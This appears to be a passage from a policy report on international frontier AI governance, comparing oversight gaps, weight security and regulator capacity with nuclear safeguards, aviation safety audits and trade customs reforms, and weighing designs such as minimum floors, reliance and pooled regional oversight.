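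A market regulator has less power over a developer that releases its model openly than over a company that sells access. The EU applies its full duties to open models with systemic risk, but a group with no sales or assets in Europe could ignore a fine. Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) point out in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* that authorities may also find it hard to trace harm back to an open model's developer. They suggest that Britain offer open-weight developers free evaluations and safety certificates to draw them into the regulatory system. Developers in countries without testers could benefit most, though a careless developer could decline.

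### Nobody reports an incident

Suppose criminals use a frontier model to break into a hospital's computers in a country where no authority collects reports of AI misuse. The police record an ordinary ransomware attack, the developer never hears about it, and the same method works on a hospital in another country a week later. The lack of a reporting system deprived other countries of a warning that could have prevented the second attack, though it did not cause the first.

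Evidence on this channel is scarce because nobody can count unreported incidents. In the best-known failure to pass on information, the EU, a well-resourced regulator, learned of the OpenAI test-environment incident from a company blog post. Most reporting duties also fall on developers, who can search their logs for signs of misuse when a model runs on their own servers but have no logs for copies of an open-weight model that other people run.

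Regulators in the developer's home country and main markets could require the developer to report serious incidents wherever they happen. Only local authorities can report incidents that the developer cannot see. They would need someone who can recognise that AI was involved and a contact abroad to notify, which takes much less skill than evaluating a model.

### When the weakest country sets the level of protection

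The barrel effect is an old idea in economics. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) compared ways separate contributions can produce a shared benefit. Usually the benefit depends on the sum of the contributions. Under a weakest-link rule, it equals the smallest contribution, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. Under a best-shot rule, it equals the largest.

Barrett's *Why cooperate?* (2007) applied the distinction to countries. In a review of the book, Anomaly (2009) gives polio as an example of a weakest-link problem, because the disease survives if any country fails to eliminate it. Climate change is different, because Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to affect the outcome.

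A country's weakness does much more damage in guarding model weights than in testing models. Weight security is close to a weakest-link problem, since a thief can steal a copy from the worst-guarded site. Testing is closer to a best-shot problem, because one thorough evaluation can serve every country if the testers share the results. Each incident report adds to what is known, and a missing report from a small country usually leaves the rest useful.

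Suppose four countries host a model's weights, and each has some chance of a failure in a given year that lets the weights out. If any one failure causes the harm and the failures are independent, the chance of harm is:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × (1 − p₄)

| Situation | Calculation | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Four hosts at 1% each | 1 − 0.99⁴ | 3.9% |
| Three hosts at 1%, one at 10% | 1 − 0.99³ × 0.90 | 12.7% |
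| Three hosts at 0%, one at 10% | 1 − 0.90 | 10.0% |
| Four hosts at 1%, plus 190 countries hosting nothing | 1 − 0.99⁴ × 1¹⁹⁰ | 3.9% |
| Four hosts at 1%, plus a new host at 10% | 1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.90 | 13.5% |

Having one weak host among four raises the total risk from 3.9% to 12.7%. Perfect security in the three strong hosts would lower it only to 10%, while bringing the weak host up to their standard would lower it back to 3.9%. The strong countries would gain from paying to improve the weak host's security themselves.

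Countries that would benefit from closing a gap in oversight may still not pay to close it. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett, 2007) reports that the worldwide benefits of eradicating smallpox were more than 400 times the costs, and that success depended on helping countries that could not eliminate the disease alone. The effort still struggled for money and nearly failed.

The probabilities in the table are invented, and the combined risk depends on the assumption that hosts fail independently. If all four hosts use the same security software, one flaw could expose them all at once. In the extreme case, where there is a 1% chance that all four fail together and otherwise none do, the chance of harm is 1% instead of 3.9%, and fixing only one host doesn't reduce it. Hosts may also hold models of very different power, so a 10% chance of losing an old model could matter less than a 1%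 chance of losing the newest.

The 190 countries that host nothing add nothing, unless activity moves to one of them, as in the last row. The calculation therefore supports the claim by the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman that AI governance is "only as good as the worst governed country, company, or technology" only for countries where something dangerous can happen. Abungu and colleagues open their paper with that quotation, but their own argument is more careful. They expect a country without leading AI firms to matter if it builds supercomputers that can train frontier models, hosts important data centres, has people who build on powerful open models, or supplies many of the workers whose ratings developers use in training. One of their main examples was India, which had 18 supercomputers from a national programme by 2023.

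### Four reasons to act internationally

Some of these channels call for international rules more than others. Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, identify four factors that give states an incentive to cooperate:

- cross-border externalities, meaning harm that falls on people in other countries
- regulatory arbitrage
- uneven governance capacity
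- interoperability, meaning whether rules and tests in different countries work together

All five channels involve harm abroad by definition, so only the other three factors distinguish them. The ratings below cover those three factors for each channel and are judgements, not measurements.

| Channel | Incentive to move to weaker rules | Importance of the local regulator's capacity | Need for compatible rules |
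|---|---|---|---|
| Relocation | Low for models on sale, higher for in-house ones | Low for models on sale, high for in-house ones | Moderate |
| Rented data centre | High | Moderate, since other governments can act | High, to trace customers |
| Stolen weights | Low, as developers want to protect their models | High | Moderate |
| Open-weight release | Moderate | High where the developer trains or publishes | Moderate |
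| Unreported incident | Low | High | High, to compare reports |

The ratings broadly agree with the results of Dennis and colleagues, who compared nine policy areas. They found strong benefits from international rules in the oversight of computing providers, model evaluations, incident monitoring, risk management, and content provenance (tracing where a piece of content came from). The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, data provenance, bias, and the distribution of chips. The American chip rule helps explain the result for chips, because one government could impose it without a treaty.

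A regulator with few staff may need a shorter list of duties, while companies and other regulators want the same duties everywhere. This conflict is easiest to resolve in incident reporting, because a country can report less often or in less detail and still use the same form as other countries.

International rules also have drawbacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions lost sovereignty, slow negotiations and fewer chances to learn from countries that try different approaches. The last drawback is serious because nobody yet knows which AI rules work.

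### Where the comparison with banking holds and fails

In frontier AI, as in banking, the authority responsible for a firm may be in one country and most of the people at risk in others. This was the problem behind BCCI and Icesave. American chip controls resemble consolidated supervision, since they follow a company through its subsidiaries abroad. But banking and frontier AI differ in four important ways.

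Frontier AI development is far more concentrated than banking. Nearly every country has banks, while Stauffacher counts only a handful of actors, in the United States, China and Europe, with everything needed to build frontier models. This is a reason to ask less of most countries, whose regulators have no frontier developer to supervise. It also makes an oversight gap in one of the few countries that host these developers more serious than a gap in an average country's banking oversight.

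Stauffacher draws a similar conclusion from the extra international requirements that regulators set after the 2008 crisis for banks whose failure could endanger the global financial system. He proposes binding rules only for AI models that exceed a very high compute threshold and also meet a capability test. The precedent supports rules that apply to a firm or its model wherever it operates. But he overstates the precedent when he writes that the rest of bank regulation stayed national, because dozens of countries outside the Basel Committee also adopted its general rules.

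The harm from frontier AI may also be impossible to undo. Depositors in BCCI and Icesave eventually got most or all of their money back, but nobody can retrieve copied weights or reverse a deadly attack, so checks made in advance protect people better than fines and compensation. This is a strong reason not to allow a country that hosts frontier development the years to phase in basic security that regulators often allow for bank capital, but it is little reason to hurry a country that hosts none.

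Frontier AI also lacks an agreed measure like the capital ratio, and compute thresholds are a poor substitute, as the case of o1-mini showed. Arms control has had the same problem. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a legal article, describes how the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1967 not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit, which the treaty did not forbid.

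Because AI safety has no single measure, it is unrealistic to expect every country to evaluate models for itself. Mock compliance is also easier, because outsiders have no one figure to ask for. Even in banking, where such a figure exists, Vietnam's weak banks reported healthy ratios for years. A country with few specialists therefore has a good case for using another regulator's tests, but other countries have less reason to accept its own assurances about a developer it hosts.

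Finally, frontier developers need large markets to pay for their models, and regulators in those markets can impose rules on developers based abroad. BCCI, a badly supervised bank, could live on deposits from small savers in dozens of countries, but a developer with a billion-dollar training bill would find it hard to do without American and European customers. This is the strongest reason to think that light duties in a low-capacity country would do little damage. Caputo and colleagues suggest a British law covering any company whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the country. Britain would rely on credible foreign regulators where it could and keep the power to step in during an emergency.

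This protection has gaps. Thieves, other criminals, state-funded developers and groups that give their models away do not need access to a market. Companies can also withdraw from only part of a market. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, released in 2025, withholds them from companies based in the EU, although people there can still use products that other companies build with them. And a large market protects other countries only if its regulator chooses to act on harm outside its borders. The American chip rule shows that the US can regulate beyond its borders, but it has used this power to slow a rival's progress, and a country worried about safety cannot count on it.

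## How nuclear, aviation and trade rules treat states with little capacity

International rules on nuclear material, air travel and customs also cover governments with very unequal resources. States with little nuclear material are exempt from most inspections. Rich and poor states have the same air safety duties, but airlines from states that don't meet them may lose access to rich countries. Under trade rules, developing countries choose when most of their customs reforms become binding.

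### Nuclear safeguards for states with little to inspect

States that join the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without having nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they do not turn civilian material into bombs. They sign a safeguards agreement, declare their nuclear material and admit inspectors. These duties create a lot of paperwork but add very little safety in a country whose only uranium is in a university laboratory. In 1974 the IAEA therefore drew up a standard small quantities protocol, which is added to the safeguards agreement and suspends many of its reporting and inspection duties. According to a guide from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2022), the protocol is meant to reduce the burden on these states while keeping the IAEA's conclusions about them sound. The Basel Core Principles for banking supervision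 attach much the same condition to proportionality.

Under the original text, a state qualified if it kept no nuclear material in a reactor or other nuclear facility and held no more than a set amount. The limit was 1 kilogram for plutonium and higher for less sensitive material, such as 10 tonnes for natural uranium. The uranium limit was substantial because the IAEA treats 10 tonnes as the amount from which someone might make one bomb.

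But the IAEA could not check whether a state stayed within the limit and so still qualified, because the protocol suspended both the state's duty to report its nuclear material and the IAEA's right to inspect it.

In the 1990s, secret nuclear programmes in Iraq and North Korea exposed gaps in the IAEA's ordinary safeguards. In June 2005 the agency's Board of Governors agreed that the small quantities protocol was also a weakness. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Board Closes Safeguards Loophole* reports that the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, offered the Board the choice of abolishing or revising the protocol and preferred abolishing it. In September the Board chose to revise it.

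| | Original protocol | Revised protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Report of all nuclear material | Suspended | Required |
| IAEA's right to inspect | Suspended | Restored |
| Notice of a new facility | Six months before nuclear material arrives | Early design information |
| State with a planned or existing facility | Could qualify if the facility held no nuclear material | Cannot qualify |

ElBaradei's preferred option would also have required regular accounting reports and routine inspections. The revised protocol still spares small states most of that work, but it gives the IAEA enough information and access to check whether a state qualifies for the exemption.

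The Board could not impose the revised text on states that already had a protocol. Each of them had to agree to the change, and according to the IAEA, 76 states had a protocol in force in 2005. In 2020, Director General Rafael Grossi wrote to 31 states that were still using the original version. By 30 June 2025, 13 states still had the original protocol and 86 had the revised one, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Grenada then decided to amend its protocol, according to Grossi's *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* (2025). In June 2026, the European Union was still urging the remaining states to follow in its *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*.

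The IAEA has put some pressure on states that still have the original small quantities protocol by refusing to draw any conclusion about their nuclear material. For 2024, it reached conclusions for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards, and the other 15 all had the original protocol. These states face no other consequence, and a country with no nuclear plans may not mind very much.

The agency also puts more effort where the danger is greater. For each state, its staff estimate how long the government would need to obtain material for a weapon by each possible route, and sort the routes into those that would take up to two years, two to five years, or longer. They check short routes and sensitive materials more often. A technically advanced country therefore receives more attention than a poor one with no facilities, although their legal duties may be the same. By mid-2025 the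 IAEA had applied the latest version of this method to 45 states. It also trains national officials who keep track of nuclear material, and in 2024 it began giving tailored help to Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana.

### Saudi Arabia's small quantities protocol

Saudi Arabia signed its safeguards agreement, with the original protocol attached, in June 2005, three months before the Board replaced the text. After the agreement took effect in 2009, the kingdom planned nuclear power stations and built a small research reactor near Riyadh. It also wanted to enrich uranium, a process that can produce reactor fuel or, if taken further, bomb material. Its crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, has said Saudi Arabia would develop nuclear weapons if Iran did.

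The revised text would have excluded a state with these plans, but the original did not because the reactor had no fuel in it. The IAEA repeatedly asked Saudi Arabia to give up the protocol, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), but the decision was up to the Saudi government. It announced in 2023 that it would accept full safeguards, and VOA reports that it made the formal request in July 2024. The protocol ended that year.

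The protocol was open to rich countries such as Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia's nuclear activities had outgrown the oversight they received, as banking had in Luxembourg and Iceland, which were also rich. The difference is that the IAEA had the expertise to inspect Saudi Arabia but lacked permission.

Full safeguards still leave gaps, so the IAEA also offers the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access, including to undeclared locations. On 22 July 2026 the United States signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia that does not require the protocol. Gardner (2026) reported for Reuters that the Biden administration's plan would have required it. The Arms Control Association's *From Rulemaker to Rulebreaker?* (2026) reports that the deal could allow Saudi Arabia to enrich uranium to 20%, a level that needs relatively little further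 enrichment to reach weapons grade. An accompanying bilateral agreement adds checks, but only at declared facilities used for the joint work.

In 2011 the United States led the effort to make stricter safeguards a condition for buying sensitive nuclear technology from members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a voluntary group of 48 exporting countries. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) describes the new deal as a "multi-billion-dollar partnership". Conditions on access to a market or technology work only while the country that sets them values them more than the sale.

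### Aviation safety audits

The 1944 Chicago Convention created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states. ICAO sets standards for pilots' licences, aircraft maintenance, air traffic control and accident investigation, and they apply to every member. A state that cannot meet a standard may notify ICAO of the difference. But other states can refuse to recognise its licences and aircraft certificates if these fall below the international minimum, so the exception is of little use outside its own airspace.

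Since 1999 ICAO has audited every state's aviation authority instead of relying on governments' assurances. Its auditors work through hundreds of questions on eight subjects: basic law, detailed regulations, the authority's organisation, its technical staff, its guidance to them, licensing, inspections, and how it resolves safety problems. The score is the percentage of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer.

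That is close to the world average, which was just under 70% in the mid-2020s. ICAO had asked every state to reach 75% by 2022. States generally score best on their laws and worst on qualified staff and on resolving the problems that inspectors find. Governments that adopted Basel rules had the same difficulty.

ICAO audits only some states each year, so a state's score may be several years old, and it describes the aviation authority rather than the airlines. But governments cannot easily hide their scores. In 2006 the heads of national aviation authorities agreed that states should consent to publication within two years and that ICAO would name any that did not. The IMF and the World Bank, by contrast, let countries keep their banking assessments private.

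ICAO auditors can issue a "significant safety concern" when they find a serious danger that a state's aviation authority is not controlling. ICAO published one about Thailand in June 2015, after auditors found faults in how Thailand certified its airlines, and withdrew it in October 2017.

ICAO also helps states with training and drafting rules through its No Country Left Behind programme, which began in 2014. Six Eastern Caribbean states, including Grenada and Saint Lucia, have reduced their work by sharing a single aviation authority. An amendment to the Chicago Convention also allows the country where an aircraft is registered to hand its safety duties to the country where the airline is based, which can inspect the aircraft more easily.

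Handing over responsibility in this way depends on trust between the two authorities. Russian airlines were flying more than 700 aircraft registered in Bermuda, and Bermuda had passed much of the oversight of them to Russia. In March 2022, after sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine cut off parts and cooperation, Bermuda decided it could no longer be confident the aircraft were safe and suspended their certificates. As a small jurisdiction with a large foreign fleet, Bermuda was in a position somewhat like Luxembourg's with BCCI, but it used its power to withdraw approval.

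### American and European restrictions on airlines

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began its own assessments of foreign aviation authorities, rather than individual airlines, in 1992, two years after a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York. If an authority falls short of ICAO standards, the FAA puts the country in Category 2. That country's airlines may keep their existing US routes, under closer inspection, but cannot add new ones or carry passengers on tickets sold under a US airline's code.

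| Country | Entered Category 2 | Returned to Category 1 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | August 2001 | December 2001 | 4 months |
| India | January 2014 | April 2015 | 1 year 3 months |
| Mexico | May 2021 | September 2023 | 2 years 4 months |
| Indonesia | April 2007 | August 2016 | 9 years 4 months |
| Thailand | December 2015 | April 2025 | 9 years 4 months |

South Korea had money, engineers and a government eager to restore its airlines' reputation. Indonesia and Thailand took far longer to regain Category 1, which suggests that a sanction can make a government want better oversight long before the government can provide it. Five cases are weak evidence, though, and a country can spend years in Category 2 because its airlines don't plan to fly to the United States.

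The EU started its common list of restricted airlines in 2006. Two years earlier, a Flash Airlines jet had crashed off Sharm el-Sheikh in Egypt and killed all 148 people on board, most of them French tourists. Switzerland had barred the airline in 2002, but the passengers did not know. The EU now shares such decisions, and can ban a single airline or every airline a country certifies.

By June 2025 the EU's list of banned airlines had 169 entries. Of these, 142 were there because the EU judged the authorities in their 17 home countries inadequate. Another 22 were from Russia, and five were listed on their own records. Many of the 17 countries were in Africa. Some of the airlines had never flown to Europe, so for them the ban is mainly a warning to travellers.

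An airline can sometimes be exempted from a ban on its country's carriers by showing that it is safe. The EU banned every Indonesian airline in 2007, but readmitted Garuda, the national carrier, and three others in 2009. It lifted the ban on the rest in stages until 2018. Exemptions keep a competent airline from being banned indefinitely because its regulator is weak, though the EU's own experts have to do more checking.

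The bans protect passengers on flights to Europe or the United States, but they don't directly protect passengers on domestic flights in the restricted country, who may have no other airline to choose. Like the host's right to refuse a bank, the bans also depend on a visible point of entry. Officials can stop an aircraft where it lands, but published model weights can enter a country without passing through any such point.

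### Oversight and accident rates

Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared the risk of dying on a scheduled passenger flight in different groups of countries. From 2008 to 2017, one passenger died for every 33.1 million boardings in the safest group, which included the United States and the EU's older members. In the riskiest group, made up of poorer countries, one died for every 1.2 million boardings, a risk about 28 times as high.

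The risk of death for passengers in the highest-risk group had also fallen by about two-thirds while ICAO's audits were expanding, from one death for every 400,000 boardings in the previous decade. Better aircraft, navigation equipment and airline training spread during the same years, and richer countries improved as well. These figures are consistent with supervision saving lives, but they cannot show how much of the improvement came from audits or bans.

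Indonesia shows the limits of ICAO scores as a measure of safety. Its score rose from about 45% in 2014 to just over 80% in 2017, but in October 2018 a Lion Air jet crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. Investigators found maintenance failures in Indonesia and a dangerous design fault in the aircraft, a Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified. Five months later the same fault contributed to a crash in Ethiopia that killed 157.

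The FAA had left much of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and other authorities had largely accepted its approval. Relying on a stronger regulator normally saves effort and improves safety, but it also means that one regulator's mistake affects every country that relies on it. After the second crash, in Ethiopia, dozens of countries, starting with China, grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. They could see that two new aircraft had crashed in similar circumstances without repeating the certification.

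### Customs reforms on a country's own timetable

The World Trade Organization's Trade Facilitation Agreement came into force in February 2017. It has 36 measures for moving goods across borders faster, such as publishing customs rules, letting traders send documents before the goods arrive, and inspecting risky shipments instead of all of them. Rich members had to apply everything at once. Each developing country sorted the measures into three categories:

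- Category A: it applies the measure when the agreement takes effect, or a year later if it is one of the least developed countries.
- Category B: it applies the measure after a delay, by a date it chooses.
- Category C: it applies the measure after a delay and once it has received help.

Nobody else assesses whether a country has sorted its measures fairly, so two governments with identical customs services may put the same measure in different categories. The agreement still requires both to apply it eventually, though a country that runs into trouble can ask for more time or move a measure from category B to category C.

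The delays can add up. For example, one of the least developed countries might promise that, with a donor's help, it will have a "single window" by the end of 2028, where traders file all their import and export papers in one place.

| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
| The country's original deadline | End of 2028 |
| After an automatic extension of three years | End of 2031 |
| Earliest date for a formal trade dispute, eight years after it applies the measure | End of 2039 |

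If the country still cannot comply after an extension, a group of experts examines its case, and the obligation does not take effect until the country has the capacity to meet it. Other developing countries get an automatic extension of at most 18 months.

In early 2025 the implementation rate was about 80% for all members and roughly half for the least developed countries. The rate is the share of obligations that should already apply, based on the dates governments have given the World Trade Organization. There is no equivalent of ICAO's audits to check whether those obligations are being met, so conditions at a border post can be worse than the rate suggests.

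Many governments have missed deadlines. Not all of the least developed countries set final dates for their Category C measures by August 2022, as they were supposed to. Governments now routinely ask for extensions, often for single windows and other measures that require several ministries to share data. Still, a government that asks for three more years is truthfully telling its trading partners that it is not ready, which a regulator that adopted a Basel rule for the sake of its reputation had no similarly respectable way to do.

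Aid is the weaker half of the bargain, because donors agreed to provide help "on mutually agreed terms", with no fixed amount for any country. The World Trade Organization set up a fund for governments that cannot find a donor, but it grants at most $30,000 to prepare a project and $200,000 to carry one out. A single window, which lets traders submit all their documents in one place, can cost millions. A poor country can therefore wait years for help, and a government that does not want the reform can blame the delay on donors. The agreement penalises neither donors nor governments for such delays.

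The reforms seem to help trade. Economists at the World Trade Organization estimated in 2023 that the agreement had added $231 billion to world trade between 2017 and 2019 and raised the least developed countries' agricultural exports by 17%. But governments chose which reforms to make first, and probably began with those that were easiest or that their exporters most wanted, so this estimate has some of the same problems as studies of Basel adoption.

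### Who judged capacity, and what stayed fixed

| | Nuclear safeguards | Aviation safety | Customs reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for every state | The ban on diverting material to weapons | The safety standards | The list of measures for all members |
| Different between states | Reports and inspections | Help received and access to some foreign routes | Deadlines and aid |
| Who judges eligibility or capacity | The state itself at first, with IAEA checks under the revised text | Auditors from ICAO, the US and the EU | The country itself |
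| What ends the special treatment or restriction | Too much nuclear material, or a planned facility | A satisfactory new assessment | The country's chosen date, or the arrival of help |

Only the aviation system measures a state's regulatory capacity, and it uses the results to find weaknesses rather than to reduce the state's duties. The nuclear protocol uses the amount of nuclear material in a country as a stand-in for danger. The trade agreement relies on what each government says about itself.

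Self-assessment is tolerable in trade because slow customs mostly hurt the country's own importers and exporters. A three-year delay in opening a single window for trade documents puts nobody in much danger. A government that hides nuclear material threatens its neighbours, so relying on self-assessment was much riskier in nuclear safeguards, even though no publicly known weapons programme has used the small quantities protocol as cover. A bad aviation authority endangers foreigners too, but other countries can keep its airlines out while it improves.

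The nuclear case also shows that a condition for losing an exemption works only if someone has the power to enforce it. The 2005 text excludes any state planning a nuclear facility, but Saudi Arabia kept the old protocol for years after it had such plans, because ending the exemption required its consent.

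## Ways to fit frontier AI obligations to capacity

Governments could fit frontier AI obligations to regulators with different capacity in at least seven ways. Stauffacher's minimum floor and the certification scheme in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) are detailed proposals. The other five adapt arrangements that governments already use for banks, aircraft or customs.

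| Design | What each country owes | Who checks | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform duties | The same full list | Reviewers from other countries | Public criticism |
| Duties scaled to capacity | A shorter list where the regulator is weaker | Whoever sorts countries into tiers | Usually nothing until the next sorting |
| Minimum floor | A few duties on extreme risks, plus whatever it chooses | An open question | An open question |
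| Later timetable | The full list, at a later date and with help | Mostly the country itself | More time or more help |
| Reliance | Acceptance of a stronger regulator's assessments | The stronger regulator | The country stops accepting the assessments |
| Pooled regional oversight | Money, staff and legal powers for a shared regulator | The shared regulator | The shared regulator penalises the developer |
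| Certification | Laws that meet an international standard, and real enforcement | An international organisation | Other countries restrict trade in AI products and chips |

### Three invented countries

This section compares the designs using three invented countries. The user country has no frontier developer and no large data centre, but its hospitals, banks and citizens use foreign models. Two of its officials can interpret a developer's test results. The host country has three large data centres, which foreign developers rent, and five officials who can interpret test results. The home country has a frontier developer, two large data centres and 40 such officials, slightly more than the EU unit that evaluates models has.

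Suppose five developers worldwide release ten frontier models a year and sell all ten in all three countries, and the home country's developer makes two of them. A regulator might then have four jobs. The staffing figures are also invented.

| Job | Specialists needed for a year |
|---|---|
| Test one model before its release | 3 |
| Review one developer's safety framework and audit report | 2 |
| Inspect the security of one large data centre | 1 |
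| Run an incident desk, which receives reports and passes warnings abroad | 1 |

### Uniform duties

If every regulator did all four jobs for every model on its market, each would need 30 specialists for testing and 10 for reviews. Inspections and an incident desk would bring the total to 41 in the user country, 44 in the host country and 43 in the home country. Even the home country would be three specialists short. The user country has only two, so it would probably file the developers' paperwork without reading it.

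Much of this work is also duplicated. The three countries would need 128 specialists between them, although 48 could do each job once.

But the same duties can require different amounts of work in different countries. An agreement could require every government to inspect the large data centres on its own territory, test the models and review the safety frameworks of developers based there, and run an incident desk. The user country would then need one specialist, the host country four and the home country 11. All three could comply with the same text without anyone having to measure their capacity.

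This version has two weaknesses. Each model gets only one official tester, whose government may want its own developer to succeed. A country's workload can also outgrow its regulator, as Luxembourg's did with BCCI. If the host country attracted two more data centres, it would need six specialists but have only five. The agreement could prevent this by barring governments from licensing data centres they cannot inspect. The regulator's capacity would then limit how many sites the country could license, while the duties for each site would stay the same.

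### Duties scaled to national capacity

Suppose instead that an international body puts every country with fewer than ten specialists in a lower tier, where the only duty is to run an incident desk. This suits the user country, which has no developer or data centre to supervise. But it leaves a serious gap in the host country, which has only five specialists and so no longer has to inspect the three data centres where the foreign developers store their model weights.

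The gap would grow if the home country's developer moved its headquarters and staff to the host country, because no regulator would then be responsible for models the company used only in-house.

The body could close both gaps by giving lighter duties only to countries that have few specialists and no frontier developer or large data centre. The capacity test would then change little, because such countries have almost nothing to inspect anyway. It would still matter for duties that arise merely because people use foreign models, such as reading developers' frameworks, but excusing a country from those duties would do other countries very little harm.

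### A minimum floor on extreme risks

Stauffacher's proposal, which the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace published in July 2026, has three layers. Binding rules would cover only two dangers: that people lose control of the most advanced systems, and that someone uses advanced AI to cause biological, cyber or military harm. A voluntary layer would consist of shared test methods, common formats for incident reports, standard model documentation, and mutual recognition of countries' assessments. Governments would keep full discretion over everything else, including content, data, public purchasing and industrial policy.

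The binding rules would apply to a model that passes a compute threshold of between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations and also shows abilities "well beyond the prior state of the art". The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations (UN) body, would review the threshold at fixed intervals.

The user country would owe almost nothing under the floor and could assign both of its specialists to local problems. The home country would have to test any of its developer's models that passed the threshold and review the developer's framework, which would take eight specialists. The host country's obligations depend on how the rules are drafted. If the rules cover only companies that train models, its data centres fall outside them. If they also cover anyone who stores or runs a covered model, the host country needs three inspectors, which it has.

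Read literally, the capability test lets dangerous models through. Three invented models show why, taking the lower threshold of 10²⁶.

| Model | Training operations | Abilities | Under the binding rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first model that could help a novice make a biological weapon | 3 × 10²⁶ | Well beyond earlier models | Yes |
| A rival's model a year later | 3 × 10²⁶ | The same | No, because it only matches the state of the art |
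| A small model trained on the first one's answers | 5 × 10²⁵ | Nearly the same | No, because it fails both tests |

A fixed danger level, such as real help with a weapon, would cover all three if it applied regardless of compute, but it would also cover more models every year and so require more testers. Stauffacher wants a narrow scope because he expects rival powers to sign only if the rules are limited and apply equally to American, Chinese, European and open models. His proposal has no inspectorate and no penalty for a government that ignores the floor, so a government could sign and only pretend to comply, as it can with Basel rules.

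Others have suggested a minimum set of prohibitions. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that countries could start with narrow agreements that all of them can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Civil society groups asked for a longer list of prohibitions, including AI that enhances chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, social scoring and biometric mass surveillance, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*.

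Any country can ban the misuse of AI models, and its police could enforce the ban against a local criminal. But the ban wouldn't make anyone test a model or guard its weights, so it can only supplement duties on developers.

### The same duties on a later timetable

Under the Trade Facilitation Agreement, poorer governments accepted every measure but chose later dates for many of them. An AI agreement could offer the same choice and name a donor for each delayed duty.

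A delay helps only if the country will eventually be able to perform the duty. If the full list includes testing every model on the market, the user country needs 39 more specialists whether the deadline is 2028 or 2038, and training them would waste money it needs elsewhere. A delay makes sense for its incident desk, which might take a year or two to set up.

The host country has a better case for help. Its five specialists may understand model tests without knowing how to inspect a data centre's locks, networks and staff checks. Foreign inspectors could do the work for a few years and train local ones. Trager and colleagues describe a precedent in aviation. A 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan found a serious safety concern, which the country resolved after experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained its officials.

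But the weights would already be in the host country's data centres while its inspectors were still learning, and nobody can take back a stolen copy. The agreement should therefore delay hosting as well as the duty to inspect. Until the host's inspections work, developers could keep their newest models out of the country, or a donor's inspectors could do the inspections from the first day. The home country has enough staff to perform its duties immediately, so it should get no delay.

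Funding is the weak point, as it was in customs reform. In September 2025 the Secretary-General told the Security Council that he had presented "innovative voluntary financing options" for building AI capacity in developing countries, according to a United Nations transcript. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, told a UN meeting in July 2026 that commitments need financing and measurable progress (*First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026). If funding is voluntary, a government can reach its deadline without the help it was promised.

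Developers' home countries have a selfish reason to pay for inspectors in the host country, because their companies' model weights are at risk there. Funding three inspectors would cost them far less than the theft of a frontier model.

### Reliance on another regulator's evaluations

Under reliance, a regulator with expert staff tests a model and shares its findings with other countries. Each country that accepts the findings can still suspend the model.

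Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which nine governments and nine companies signed on 9 November, comes closest to this among 2026 texts. Signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". The word "recognized" would let a small regulator adopt another country's standard without writing its own. The declaration doesn't require signatories to accept another country's test results, but they agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository.

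Reading those findings takes staff too. If reading another regulator's reports takes a tenth of the work of doing the tests and reviews, covering ten models and five developers would take four specialists instead of 40. With one specialist on the incident desk, the user country has one left, who could read a quarter of the material. That person would do best to focus on the models that local hospitals and banks use most.

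The host country can rely on other regulators to test models, but it has to check the security of its data centers itself, because model tests don't cover who can enter a server room. The home country has to oversee its own developer, because the other countries rely on its regulator to do so.

That position creates a conflict of interest, which relying countries could reduce by asking for a second regulator's opinion. These countries would also share any mistake the testers made, as the countries that accepted the American approval of the Boeing 737 MAX did. Some test results also don't apply in other countries. A foreign regulator that tests in English learns little about how a model responds to dangerous requests in Swahili, so a user country may have to test that itself.

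### Pooled regional oversight

Pooling specialists and relying on foreign evaluations work better together than either does alone. Suppose ten neighbouring countries are each like the user country. On its own, each has one specialist to spare after staffing its incident desk, which is too few to test a single model. Together they have 20 specialists. If three run a shared incident desk and four read foreign evaluations, the other 13 could test four models a year.

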